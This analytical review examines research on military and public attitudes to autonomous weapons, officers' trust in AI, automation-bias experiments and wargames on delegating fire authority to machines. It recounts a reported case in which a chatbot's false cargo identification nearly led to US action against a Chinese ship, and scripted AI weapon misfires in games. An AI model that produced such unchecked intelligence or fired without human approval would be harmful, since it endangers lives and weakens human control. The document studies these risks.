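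Turunen and Keinonen's *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* surveyed officers with roughly 10 to 15 years of service who were taking Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. The 134 who answered were 69% of those invited, a much higher response rate than the US practitioner survey had. They strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks as long as a human stayed involved. Many wrote that responsibility for lethal force should always lie with a human. Some thought that AI could give orders to autonomous systems, but not to people.

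Officers surveyed in autumn 2025 were much less willing than earlier groups to restrict AI to routine data collection and monitoring. Most answers favoured using AI as widely as possible, on the grounds that limits would give an adversary the advantage. Each course has new students, so the difference doesn't show that individual officers changed their minds. Officers also had to assume that the use was legal and that other NATO members had approved something similar, which removed two obvious reasons to object.

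It is unclear what the Finnish officers meant by human involvement. Turunen and Keinonen summarise the requirement as a human "on the loop", but they also describe officers who wanted a human "in the loop" to make the final decision. They point out that a commander decides whether to use an AI-operated weapon, so the decision stays with a human in any case. If that decision is enough, even a weapon that nobody supervises after launch would meet the requirement.

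### Are people closer to the weapons more permissive?

There is only weak evidence that soldiers and officials accept autonomous weapons more readily than civilians do. In 2019, the year of the cadet survey, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned a poll that included 1,000 Australians. Galliott and Wyatt report that 59% of them opposed autonomous weapons, 16% supported them and 25% were unsure. The cadets seem somewhat more permissive, with about 47% unwilling to deploy beside such a weapon, but only 13.2% were fully willing. The 12-point difference could easily come from the questions, because the Australians were asked about the weapons in general and the cadets about serving with them.

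*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the largest recent survey of the public. It surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three were non-lethal, such as finding enemy supply routes in satellite images. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and an AI-controlled defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units" without human intervention.

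The autonomous defence system had the lowest average in every country, but the average fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) In the other eight countries, the public was on average roughly neutral about the system or leaned towards accepting it. AI-controlled drones that jam enemy communications scored higher, so people objected to the combination of autonomy with killing.

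Jungherr and colleagues also measured moral opposition by asking how strongly people agreed with statements such as that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. People who agreed more strongly gave the autonomous defence system lower ratings, but their general view of AI's benefits to society predicted the ratings about four times as strongly as their moral opposition did.

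The public survey shows that ordinary people are not uniformly hostile to a weapon that many practitioners would forbid. Its average rating can't be compared directly with the 56% of US practitioners who would propose a red line, because a person might give the defence system a 5 and still want a rule that a human must authorise attacks, or give it a 3 and think a ban pointless. Public opinion also varies by country and question. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier surveys, 71% of respondents to a 2015 poll preferred their country to use remotely operated weapons rather than autonomous ones, while a 2024 survey in Japan found no significant preference between the two.

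### Does agreement weaken closer to the battlefield?

Agreement among the US practitioners seems to be strongest on nuclear use and to fall as decisions become more tactical. The top of the list fits this pattern well. Agreement is 96% on nuclear use and 56% on lethal autonomy, a gap of 40 points, or about 44 people if all 111 answered.

The rest of the list fits less well. Mass surveillance came last, although it is not a battlefield decision. More people would forbid autonomous cyber operations than autonomous killing, even though 73% of the panel named cyber defence as one of the military's main opportunities for AI. The stated purpose of the red lines, to prevent escalation or large-scale harm, explains the order better. People choosing rules for that purpose would start with nuclear war, then clashes between states, and be less sure about a single autonomous strike or a surveillance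 programme. The items in the middle of the list, at 70%, 67% and 65%, are also only a few people apart.

The wording probably contributed too. A rule that humans must decide on nuclear use matches existing US policy, so endorsing it requires no change. The red line on lethal autonomy could outlaw missile defences that navies already rely on, if read literally. All respondents also saw the options in the same order, and people tend to pick options near the top of a list. If the nuclear red lines came first, the order would have increased support for them, though probably not by 40 points.

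In the same survey, 62% of the 42 respondents to the nuclear section supported "red lines or prohibitions on specific uses" when asked how arms control should deal with AI in nuclear systems. That is 34 points below the 96% who wanted humans to decide on nuclear use. The respondents were a smaller group, and the question concerned international agreements, which some people may doubt would work. But the gap shows that a red line can lose a lot of support when it becomes a policy to negotiate.

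The nuclear respondents also rated how far they would trust current AI with different functions in a nuclear crisis. They gave some trust to protective functions and very little to command authority. This is better evidence that the type of decision matters, because the question and scale were the same for every function, so a change in wording can't explain the difference. However, trusting a machine to do a job is different from letting it act without approval.

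The evidence that people demand less human control over defensive weapons is weaker for officials and soldiers. None of the seven red lines concerned defence, nor did any of the four robots that Galliott and Wyatt described to the cadets. The public survey included a defensive weapon, which got the lowest rating of the six uses, but no matching offensive one. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive version would have met stronger moral opposition, which is plausible but untested.

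The most direct evidence is Horowitz's 2016 study of the American public, which Galliott and Wyatt cite. Opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48% to 27% when the weapons protected US soldiers and were more effective than remotely operated ones. Because both conditions changed together, the result doesn't show how much of the fall was due to protection. It also doesn't show whether officers would react the same way if asked, for example, whether a ship's crew must approve every shot at an incoming missile.

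## What do experiments show about officers' trust in AI and their checking of its advice?

Senior US officers trusted a military AI system more when a human kept some control over it, but the number of civilians it killed affected their trust far more. In another experiment, cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, switched to a wrong answer on an algorithm's advice about half as often as civilians of similar age and education. Both results are mildly encouraging for those who want humans to keep approving attacks. But in another laboratory test, people usually deferred to a robot that contradicted them, even though its advice was random.

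### A conjoint experiment, step by step

Practitioners who pick red lines from a list judge each feature of a weapon separately, so their answers don't show whether they would accept more autonomy in exchange for better accuracy. A conjoint experiment measures such trade-offs by asking people to rate complete descriptions whose features vary at random.

Lushenko, a professor at the US Army War College, ran one in October 2023 with officers studying there and at the Naval War College, and published it in January 2026. The US military draws its generals and admirals from officers like these. The experiment went as follows:

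1. Each officer read that the US Army was using a new AI technology in a large war against an enemy of similar strength.
2. Software filled in nine features of the technology at random: its platform, purpose, precision and degree of autonomy, how many civilians it killed, how many soldiers it saved, how much it contributed to the mission, who regulated it, and which other country had adopted it.
3. The officer rated his or her trust in the technology from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust).
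4. The officer repeated this for nine descriptions in all.

In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, Lushenko reported a sample of nearly 100 officers, who gave more than 800 ratings. He called it a convenience sample, which does not represent the US military as a whole. To check for careless answers, he showed each officer one description twice, and the two ratings agreed 87% of the time.

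The main statistic is the average marginal component effect. It is the average change in the rating when one feature switches from one level to another, while the other features vary as they did in the experiment. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.5 is the midpoint. For precision, the calculation is:

effect = mean trust at maximum precision − mean trust at moderate precision = 0.70 − 0.59 = 0.11

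The subtraction isolates the effect of precision because the software assigned precision at random, so descriptions with maximum and moderate precision had, on average, the same mix of purposes, casualties and other features. On the original five-point scale, the effect is a rise from about 3.4 to 3.8.

Lushenko describes the statistic as a change in the probability of trust, which is easy to misread. The officers gave ratings, so 0.11 means that the average rating rose by 11% of the length of the scale, not that 11 more officers in every 100 came to trust the system.

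The effect of precision also depends on which other features the experiment included. The experiment chose every level of a feature with equal probability, so the averages cover some odd technologies, such as a communications relay that causes civilian deaths. Precision might have a larger or smaller effect among the weapons that an army would consider buying.

### What raised and lowered the officers' trust

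The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each average is given the size of the sample.

| Feature | Level | Mean trust | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Maximum | 0.70 (0.67–0.73) | +0.11 against moderate |
| | Substantial | 0.62 (0.59–0.65) | |
| | Moderate | 0.59 (0.56–0.63) | Baseline |
| Autonomy | Human keeps some control | 0.68 (0.65–0.71) | Baseline |
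| | Full | 0.59 (0.56–0.62) | −0.09 |
| Purpose | Intelligence collection | 0.68 (0.64–0.72) | +0.07 against strikes |
| | Protection | 0.66 (0.62–0.69) | +0.05 against strikes |
| Civilian deaths | Highest level | 0.47 (0.43–0.50) | −0.31 against 0–2 deaths |
| Contribution to the mission | High | 0.67 (0.64–0.70) | +0.05 against medium |
| Regulation | International | 0.67 (0.64–0.70) | +0.09 against none |
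| | US only | 0.66 (0.63–0.69) | |
| Other country using it | Any of six | About 0.65 | None found |

The officers trusted systems that shared control between human and machine more than systems that a human operated manually. Fully autonomous systems scored lowest, at 0.59, but this is still above the midpoint, so on average the officers leaned slightly towards trusting them. That average includes harmless jobs such as relaying messages. Lushenko found that combining full autonomy with strikes reduced trust by 0.12. One officer did not rule out strike systems "without a human to hold accountable" but demanded precision above 95%.

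Civilian deaths had more than three times as large an effect on officers' trust ratings as full autonomy did. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because officers were told how many people the technology had killed, while a commander deciding whether to approve a mission has only a forecast. Lushenko defines trust as a belief that the system will work as expected, but some of the drop in ratings may instead reflect disapproval of the deaths.

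The officers trusted systems under US regulation almost as much as those under international regulation, which Lushenko emphasises, and the difference was not statistically significant. Their trust seems to have depended on whether anyone regulated the technology.

Officers' trust in a technology did not detectably depend on whether China, Russia, an ally or a partner also used it. Each of the six countries in the experiment appeared in only about 140 ratings, so Lushenko could have missed a small effect. An officer can want a system because the enemy has one and still not trust it, so the result is consistent with the Finnish officers' opposing limits on AI because an adversary would benefit. One of Lushenko's respondents pointed out that if China had adopted a technology, it might also have developed ways to counter it.

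### Battlefield or war room?

The officers in the 2026 article rated the US Army's use of a technology in a scenario where war had already begun. The features included whether the technology worked on the ground, in the air or in space, and how many soldiers it saved. The scenario did not describe AI advising a president or a general on strategy. Lushenko nevertheless presents the article as evidence about AI in "strategic-level decision-making", meaning the deliberations in which leaders consider whether to use force and how to end a war.

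In his article for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko described the same survey as a study of trust in AI "on the battlefield" and related the results to lethal autonomous weapons. That description fits the survey's questions much better.

Lushenko defends the broader reading, arguing that senior officers probably judge AI by similar standards at every level of war because they have to connect battlefield operations with strategic goals. He also cites a study of British officers that found a largely consistent set of considerations across tactical, operational and strategic uses. But he cites other research in which service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room, and he suggests that sceptics could repeat the experiment with explicitly strategic scenarios. His claim about strategy is a hypothesis until someone does. The experiment is more useful as evidence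 of which weapon features make officers more comfortable with a system they have only read about.

### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Officers' trust in a system described to them is a poor guide to how carefully they would check its advice. Besides automation bias, an approver can make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting good advice from a machine. Both mistakes have contributed to deaths. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people, and crews' habit of relying on the automated settings made the accidents more likely. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of the plane as civilian.

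Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested for both mistakes among 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and its tail. They first practised on five clear pictures without a time limit and learned after each whether they were right. They then had 10 or 7 seconds for each of ten scored rounds, in which some of the features were partly or fully covered.

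In each round, the participant gave an answer and then usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The participant could then keep the first answer or change it. In rounds without advice, the first answer stood. The researchers described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still being tested, and they randomised whether the advice was right.

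People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those with a little experience relied on it too much, and the overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn liken this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. They justified testing members of the general public partly by saying there was no reason to expect soldiers to do such a task differently.

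Their later work casts doubt on that assumption. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted mistakes only in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

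| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with advice from an algorithm | 516 | 1,592 |
| Automation bias: switched to a wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Algorithm aversion: did not switch to correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The first two percentages understate how often automation bias occurred, because they include rounds in which the algorithm was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues also analysed only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. They estimated that cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3% of the time (interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%).

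The aversion figures are much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues counted someone as following advice only if that person switched to it. The 516 rounds appear to be all the easier ones in which cadets received the algorithm's advice, which should have been right in about half of them, or roughly 258. So 229 rejections would mean cadets turned down nearly 90% of the correct advice they received, which is implausible for people who got 77% of the practice rounds right. Most of them had probably chosen the right answer at first and kept it when the advice matched it. If so, the similar percentages in the two groups are weak evidence of how much either distrusts algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

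The researchers' description of the adviser also affected the cadets. They switched answers in 8.5% of rounds when told it had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested, but it hardly mattered whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. In real life it usually would be, as long as the claims about testing were honest. In the experiment, though, the researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other one.

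### How far the cadet result carries

The scored rounds had time limits, so the cadets worked under some pressure. But no lives depended on their answers, and they were offered a small course credit for completing the survey, not for answering correctly. An officer with a real target on the screen might check more carefully, or might accept the machine's warning for fear of missing an attacker.

The comparison group also makes the results harder to interpret, because its members got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing between two options. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their first answer to an adviser's, so some of the apparent automation bias may be ordinary uncertainty. Kahn and colleagues still found a clear difference between the groups after adjusting for practice scores, but a score out of five is a rough measure of skill.

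The public had also answered in 2022, three years before the cadets and largely before chatbots became common. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft from its shape does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person still knows little about AI. They tentatively attribute the cadets' better performance to military training and courses on AI, but they did not test that explanation, and engineering students might have done equally well.

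It is unknown whether serving officers would do as well. Kahn and colleagues chose cadets because they will become officers and already receive military training, and they call for similar experiments with sergeants, other branches and mid-career officers. There is some evidence that age or experience matters. According to Lushenko's article for the Modern War Institute, nearly 500 cadets in university officer-training programmes answered the same questions about trust as the war college officers in November 2023. The cadets trusted AI more, and were more willing to work with an inaccurate system if it contributed a lot to the mission. This suggests that serving officers are more cautious than cadets, although officers who express caution in a survey may be less cautious when they use AI on a busy shift.

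The most serious limit may be that the advice was wrong about half the time, which an attentive cadet could see in the easier rounds. A military would never field a system that inaccurate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software of varying accuracy. An officer who has accepted 200 good suggestions in a row has less reason to look closely at the next one, so the cadets' 8.3% is probably too low an estimate for a system that is usually right.

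### Overtrust in decisions to kill

People did much worse in a simulation of drone strikes. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 135 participants a series of eight images, each displayed for about two-thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, either physically present or projected on a screen, gave its opinion. The participant then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants before the task that mistakes could kill children.

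The robot's opinions were random. It disagreed with participants in half of the rounds, and when it did, they reversed their identification 58.3% of the time and their decision about killing 61.9% of the time. Their initial identifications were right in 72.1% of rounds, but accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. These figures imply that when the robot disagreed, participants gave up correct identifications about 53% of the time and incorrect ones about 72% of the time, so they were not following it blindly.

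The task probably explains much of the cadets' lower rate. In the easier rounds, cadets could compare an aircraft's wings with a guide, whereas Holbrook and colleagues removed the evidence before the robot spoke. Participants in the robot experiment rated their initial confidence at only 55 out of 100 on average, and those who kept their answers had been more confident than those who changed them. They also never learned whether the robot had been right, so they couldn't discover that it was useless. Holbrook and colleagues say that they did not intend to model real military targeting. But real approvers must sometimes judge a blurred video or an intercepted call that they can't verify, which is closer to the robot experiment than to the aircraft test.

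Participants in the military field study *Robots in the moral loop* described themselves as more sceptical. They received advice on ethical decisions from either a robot or a human. Many in the robot group questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none mentioned following its advice blindly. But people who defer to a machine can usually find their own reason for agreeing with it, so these accounts are weaker evidence than a count of how often people changed their answers. People may also be warier of a machine when it gives moral advice than when it identifies a vehicle.

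### The false report about a Chinese ship

A recent case shows how bad advice from AI can reach the person who approves an action. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026) describes how the US military prepared to act against a Chinese ship in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, after an intelligence report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

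*How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, an Indian Express summary of CNN's reporting, reports that a Special Operations Command analyst gave a chatbot classified intercepts and open-source information, including details of a ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn its conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated through the military. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board the ship when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found the mistake. CNN relied on anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command where the intelligence originated responded to its questions.

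Keating (2026) in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but it isn't clear whether the analyst trusted the chatbot too much or had no time to check. Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI had increased the pressure to produce reports quickly. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, told Keating that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question their sources, and that AI makes it easier to be confident without knowing where the data came from.

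The experiments always identified the adviser, but the people who might have approved the boarding were reading what looked like an ordinary intelligence report. Officials apparently discovered the chatbot's part in it only during the late check. Automation bias as studied in the laboratory may therefore not have been the problem for these approvers, because an approver can't be suitably sceptical of a machine's advice without knowing that it came from a machine.

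CNN's sources also said that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. Their claim is hard to compare with the West Point result, which it seems to contradict, because they were giving impressions and comparing younger analysts with older ones rather than with civilians. The tasks also differed, since a cadet needed a few seconds to check an aircraft's wings, whereas the analyst would have had to go back through a manifest and intercepted communications.

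Other wartime cases are more disputed. Keating cites a report that, early in the war in Gaza, Israeli personnel acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a system that identified suspected Hamas members. Kahn and colleagues think early accounts that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, better training for individual operators would have changed little, because they were applying a standard their commanders had set. An experiment on individuals can't detect overreliance that comes from such a standard.

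The US strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people. Keating says the likely cause was outdated data in a targeting system. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame humans. Both accounts could be true, since humans are responsible for keeping the data current. An approver who checks a target against the same outdated data will not catch the mistake.

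### What an approval gate is worth

Suppose a decision-support system suggests 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. Without a human check, all 100 mistakes go through. If a person must approve each target, the number of mistakes that go through depends on how often that person would have been right alone and how often they follow the system's advice when their own judgment differs.

If the cadets' first answers were as accurate in the scored rounds as in practice, then by a rough calculation they would have made the same mistake as the machine in about 23 of the 100 cases, switched to its wrong answer in about 8 more, and caught the other 69. The participants in the robot experiment would have been right at first in about 72 cases but kept their answer in only 34 of them. Someone who always agrees with the machine would catch none. These numbers are not forecasts for a real unit, where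 the suggestions would be harder or easier to judge and the software would usually be right. Most of the mistakes the cadets would have missed were ones they would have made without the machine, so resisting bad advice would not have been enough to catch them.

In both experiments, people also committed to an answer before they heard the advice. When software suggests a target that an officer has not yet seen, the officer has no earlier answer to defend. Officers could well catch a smaller share of the software's mistakes in that case, though neither experiment tested this.

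A military could help approvers catch more errors by giving them time, a separate source of evidence, and a note of which parts of a report AI produced. A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs push users to verify a machine's output independently, while simplistic explanations of the output can make misplaced trust worse. Such measures slow an attack, which is a drawback when the military bought the software mainly for speed. One of CNN's sources, quoted in Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or attacks on friendly forces.

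An approver who catches few mistakes still has some value, because commanders know whom to hold responsible and the pause before approval gives other people a chance to notice a problem, as they did with the Chinese ship.

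## How much authority do wargame players give to autonomous weapons?

In a crisis game about Taiwan played in autumn 2025, every group decided against letting a new AI weapon fire by itself, and none changed its mind as the crisis got worse. In an older game set in East Asia, players changed how autonomous their machines were to show resolve, and the machines' speed led to escalation that nobody had intended.

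A human approval step can catch mistakes only if commanders keep it. Wargames are one of the few places where researchers can watch people decide whether to do so, but few games offer that choice. Many organisers of games about military AI wanted to study other questions, such as whether AI changes a country's strategy or how robotic vehicles perform in ground combat.

### A new weapon in the Taiwan Strait

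The largest of these games had 214 players in 48 teams. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran it at Stanford University with people from universities, intelligence agencies, the armed forces and government. They acknowledge in *Human vs. Machine* that the sample leaned towards the US perspective.

Each team played the deputies of the top US security officials, such as the deputy secretary of defense, and advised the president. In the scenario, set in 2026, the United States sends an aircraft carrier and its escorts towards Taiwan, and Chinese forces shadow them. Boats of China's maritime militia swerve close to the American ships and fire light weapons at a helicopter without hitting anyone. The American commander holds fire but asks for permission to switch on a new AI system that links all the ships' defences, ranks targets and distinguishes friend from foe. The system has passed its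 tests, but nobody has used it in a crisis.

The briefing gave the teams strong reasons to let the system fire by itself. Crews were overworked, the existing defences could not react quickly enough, and full autonomy would make the system 25% to 30% more effective. The president's priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis, which gave the teams reasons both for and against full autonomy.

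The teams then recommended orders for the fleet. Three of the options set who would control the new weapon:

- The AI picks the targets and decides when to fire.
- The AI picks the targets and a human decides when to fire.
- A human decides both.

The other four options were to fire at nearby Chinese vessels, hold fire unless fired upon, hold fire unless the president approved firing, or hold fire at all costs. Teams could select as many of the seven options as they liked, so a team could combine automatic fire with an order to hold fire unless fired upon. That combination gives the AI much less freedom than automatic fire alone.

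Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied what teams were told about the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. Teams read that the weapon had assessed threats correctly either 70% to 85% or 95% to 99% of the time in tests. They also read either that the crew had only basic training, much of it on computers, or that the crew was well trained and the system had been tested under high stress.

Neither fact made a statistically significant difference to what the teams recommended. In an earlier version of the study, with 107 players in 21 teams, Lamparth and colleagues saw a hint that accuracy mattered, but it was not significant then or after they doubled the sample. This is surprising because the war college officers in Lushenko's experiment trusted a system considerably more when it was more precise.

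The two results may not conflict, since 48 teams are too few to detect anything but a large effect. For example, if 24 teams read about each level of accuracy, and 6 allowed automatic fire with the less accurate weapon and 12 with the more accurate one, even that doubling would not be statistically significant in a standard test. The officers also gave hundreds of individual ratings, while each Stanford team gave one set of recommendations.

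Lamparth and colleagues mainly compared the human teams with language models playing the same game, and they do not report how many human teams allowed automatic fire. The best evidence on that choice comes from one of the players, Keating (2026). *How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes a session he played in, which Stanford's Hoover Institution held in Washington in autumn 2025 with political staffers and specialists on China. His group played senior Chinese generals and had to advise their president on a similar system, which had reached 95% accuracy in tests.

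After a tense discussion, the group recommended switching the system on but requiring a final human order before it fired. According to Keating, all of the groups kept a human in the loop, despite assurances that the system was reliable, and they stuck to that decision however far the crisis escalated. He does not say how many groups there were. This was also only one session, and other teams that have played the game may have chosen differently.

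### The misfire that every team gets

Keating's group had asked for a human to approve each shot, but a few days later in the scenario, the AI system opened fire on an American ship and killed people aboard. The organisers had scripted the accident. In the published American version, the president chooses fully automatic fire regardless of what the team recommends. Three days and hundreds of incidents later, a US destroyer connected to the system fires on militia boats and kills Chinese fishermen.

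Every team gets the misfire, so the game provides no evidence about how often such a weapon would misfire or whether a human in the loop would prevent it. The accident sets up the second round, in which the teams plan a response. Lamparth and colleagues told some teams that China was moving to take control of the sea and airspace around Taiwan, and others that it had condemned the attack but called for calm. This difference significantly affected what the teams chose.

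In the published script, the second round offers responses such as diplomacy, sanctions, cyber operations and an invasion, but no new decision about the weapon's setting. Teams therefore could not formally withdraw permission for automatic fire after the accident, or relax stricter rules as war came closer. Keating says the groups stuck to their decision, which may mean that they were asked about the setting again in his session, or only that nobody argued for a change.

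Teams that had recommended aggressive action in the first round did so again in the second 94% of the time, compared with 65% of those that had started with de-escalatory action. Lamparth and colleagues classified all three settings for the weapon as aggressive, even the one in which a human picks the target and decides when to fire, so these figures do not show that teams willing to delegate to a machine were more warlike than the rest.

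### Why the players may have been cautious

Players in Keating's session were cautious even though navies already let the Phalanx gun fire automatically in a similar emergency. A machine that fires at a crowded boat in peacetime could start a war, whereas a Phalanx that fires at the wrong moment into an empty sky only wastes ammunition. Players who kept a human in the loop for the boats might well have let a missile defence system fire automatically.

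The players also had roles far senior to those of the people under pressure. The overworked crews existed only in the briefing, and Keating's group discussed them in a comfortable conference room. An adviser can easily require human approval when somebody else will have to give it in the few seconds available. A ship's captain who expects an attack within minutes might ask for more freedom, as the commander in the script does.

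### Autonomy as a signal

Players may also increase a weapon's autonomy for reasons unrelated to how well it shoots. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the US policy research institute RAND, describes a wargame in which players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment. Yuna Wong, who led the study, outlined the scenario in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China dominated the region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were working to counter its power, and every side had AI and autonomous systems. Wong's team wanted to know whether conflicts can escalate at machine speed if countries make decisions at machine speed.

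The reasoning behind such a signal comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Keating describes how Horowitz, in a 2019 paper, applied this reasoning to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy could have programmed weapons to fire on any Soviet ship that crossed the American blockade. If the Soviet leaders had believed him, they would have known that he could not back down at the last minute. But he would also have been trusting a machine not to misread an ambiguous move by a Soviet captain.

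A signal of this kind works only if the other side knows about it, and a setting in a ship's software is harder to see than a missing steering wheel. If a government announces that its weapons will fire automatically, its rival may suspect a bluff. The announcement also works only if nobody can quickly switch the weapons back, so a country that wants the full effect has to give up the ability to abort, the last control it would otherwise keep.

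RAND found that the speed of the autonomous systems did lead to inadvertent escalation in the game. Its summary gives that outcome without the moves that led to it, but the general mechanism is easy to illustrate with two imaginary countries:

1. Country A sets its patrol drones to return fire automatically and says so publicly, to convince Country B that it will not back down.
2. Country B does the same with its own drones.
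3. One of B's drones mistakes a sharp turn by an A drone for an attack, and fires.
4. A's drones return fire within seconds, B's respond to that, and the exchange spreads to nearby ships.
5. Both governments learn of the battle after it has begun, and each has evidence that the other side attacked.

Each government chose a setting that was reasonable by itself, and neither decided to start a battle. If a person had to approve each shot, the pause at step 4 would let someone ask whether the first shot was a mistake. That pause is useful even if the approver is no better than the machine at identifying targets, and experiments on individual approvers cannot measure this benefit.

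RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because an enemy who attacks them will kill people and can expect retaliation. It also concluded that machines will probably be worse than humans at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. If so, a country that tries to look determined by delegating more to machines also makes it harder for its opponent to back away safely.

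The findings come from a single wargame, and RAND calls its report exploratory. The game also used no real autonomous systems. In a wargame, the organisers' rules or judgments decide how machines react to each other, so the escalation depended partly on what the organisers expected such machines to do. This objection applies less to the players' use of autonomy settings as a signal, since the players came up with it themselves. Questionnaires about accuracy, law and accountability would be unlikely to reveal signalling as a motive.

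### When the rival's AI is unknown

In early 2023 CSIS ran two games, described in *Algorithmic Stability*, to test whether uncertainty about a rival's AI makes a crisis more dangerous. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, advised an invented country called Green State. Its ally, Orange State, was in a territorial dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons.

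CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and put them in separate rooms with identical information, except for one intelligence estimate. One group knew how much AI Purple had built into its armed forces and government, and the other did not. The players didn't know that CSIS had scripted Purple's moves so that it would escalate in every round:

- In the first round there was a crisis but no war, and players chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options.
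- In the second, Purple hit an airfield and a naval base in Orange with cruise missiles, and four of Green's military advisers died. Players chose a military response and the part of Purple's command network to attack.
- In the third, Purple struck Green's satellites, early-warning radars and bomber airfields, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

CSIS found no significant difference between the groups in the kinds of response they chose, how forceful their first responses were, which part of the network they attacked, or how likely they thought nuclear escalation was. In the first round, more than 60% of players in each group combined instruments such as diplomacy and sanctions. CSIS concluded that AI had no observable effect on strategy.

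That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports. Both groups faced a rival that used AI, so the games tested the effect of knowing more or less about the rival's AI. Testing whether AI itself makes a crisis worse would require a third group facing a rival without AI, which CSIS suggests adding in future games. With 29 people, the experiment could also have missed moderate effects, particularly since the players in each room discussed their choices and probably influenced one another.

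There was one significant difference. In the third round, the players who knew Purple's capabilities chose limited strikes, while those who did not know chose a stronger conventional response, which they called escalating to de-escalate. CSIS takes this as a sign that countries might escalate in order to probe a rival whose AI they don't understand. The explanation is plausible, but the result could be luck. CSIS reports at least six comparisons between the groups, and if each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one among six independent comparisons would be about 26%:

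1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

The players never set the autonomy of any weapon, so the games provide little direct evidence about approval gates, but the players' discussions are more relevant. Those who knew about Purple's AI considered attacking the systems that helped Purple's leaders make decisions, hoping to slow the crisis and give humans a chance to respond. They also worried that Purple's software might treat extra reconnaissance flights as preparation for an attack. They responded to machine speed by seeking delay, through diplomacy or by confusing the enemy's software, when the country they were playing was already under missile attack.

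CSIS also asserts that no senior leader is likely to hand all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis. This may be true of presidents and defence ministers, but the games did not test it, and few people propose handing over all decisions. Leaders are more likely to face the choice of whether to let a ship or a missile battery fire by itself.

### Robots in ground combat

Radio jamming may create the strongest incentive to stop requiring human approval, and RAND researchers included it in a much more tactical experiment. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted the rules of a commercial board game to simulate combat between American and Russian companies, units of roughly 100 to 200 soldiers. Participants played once as a baseline and once with AI.

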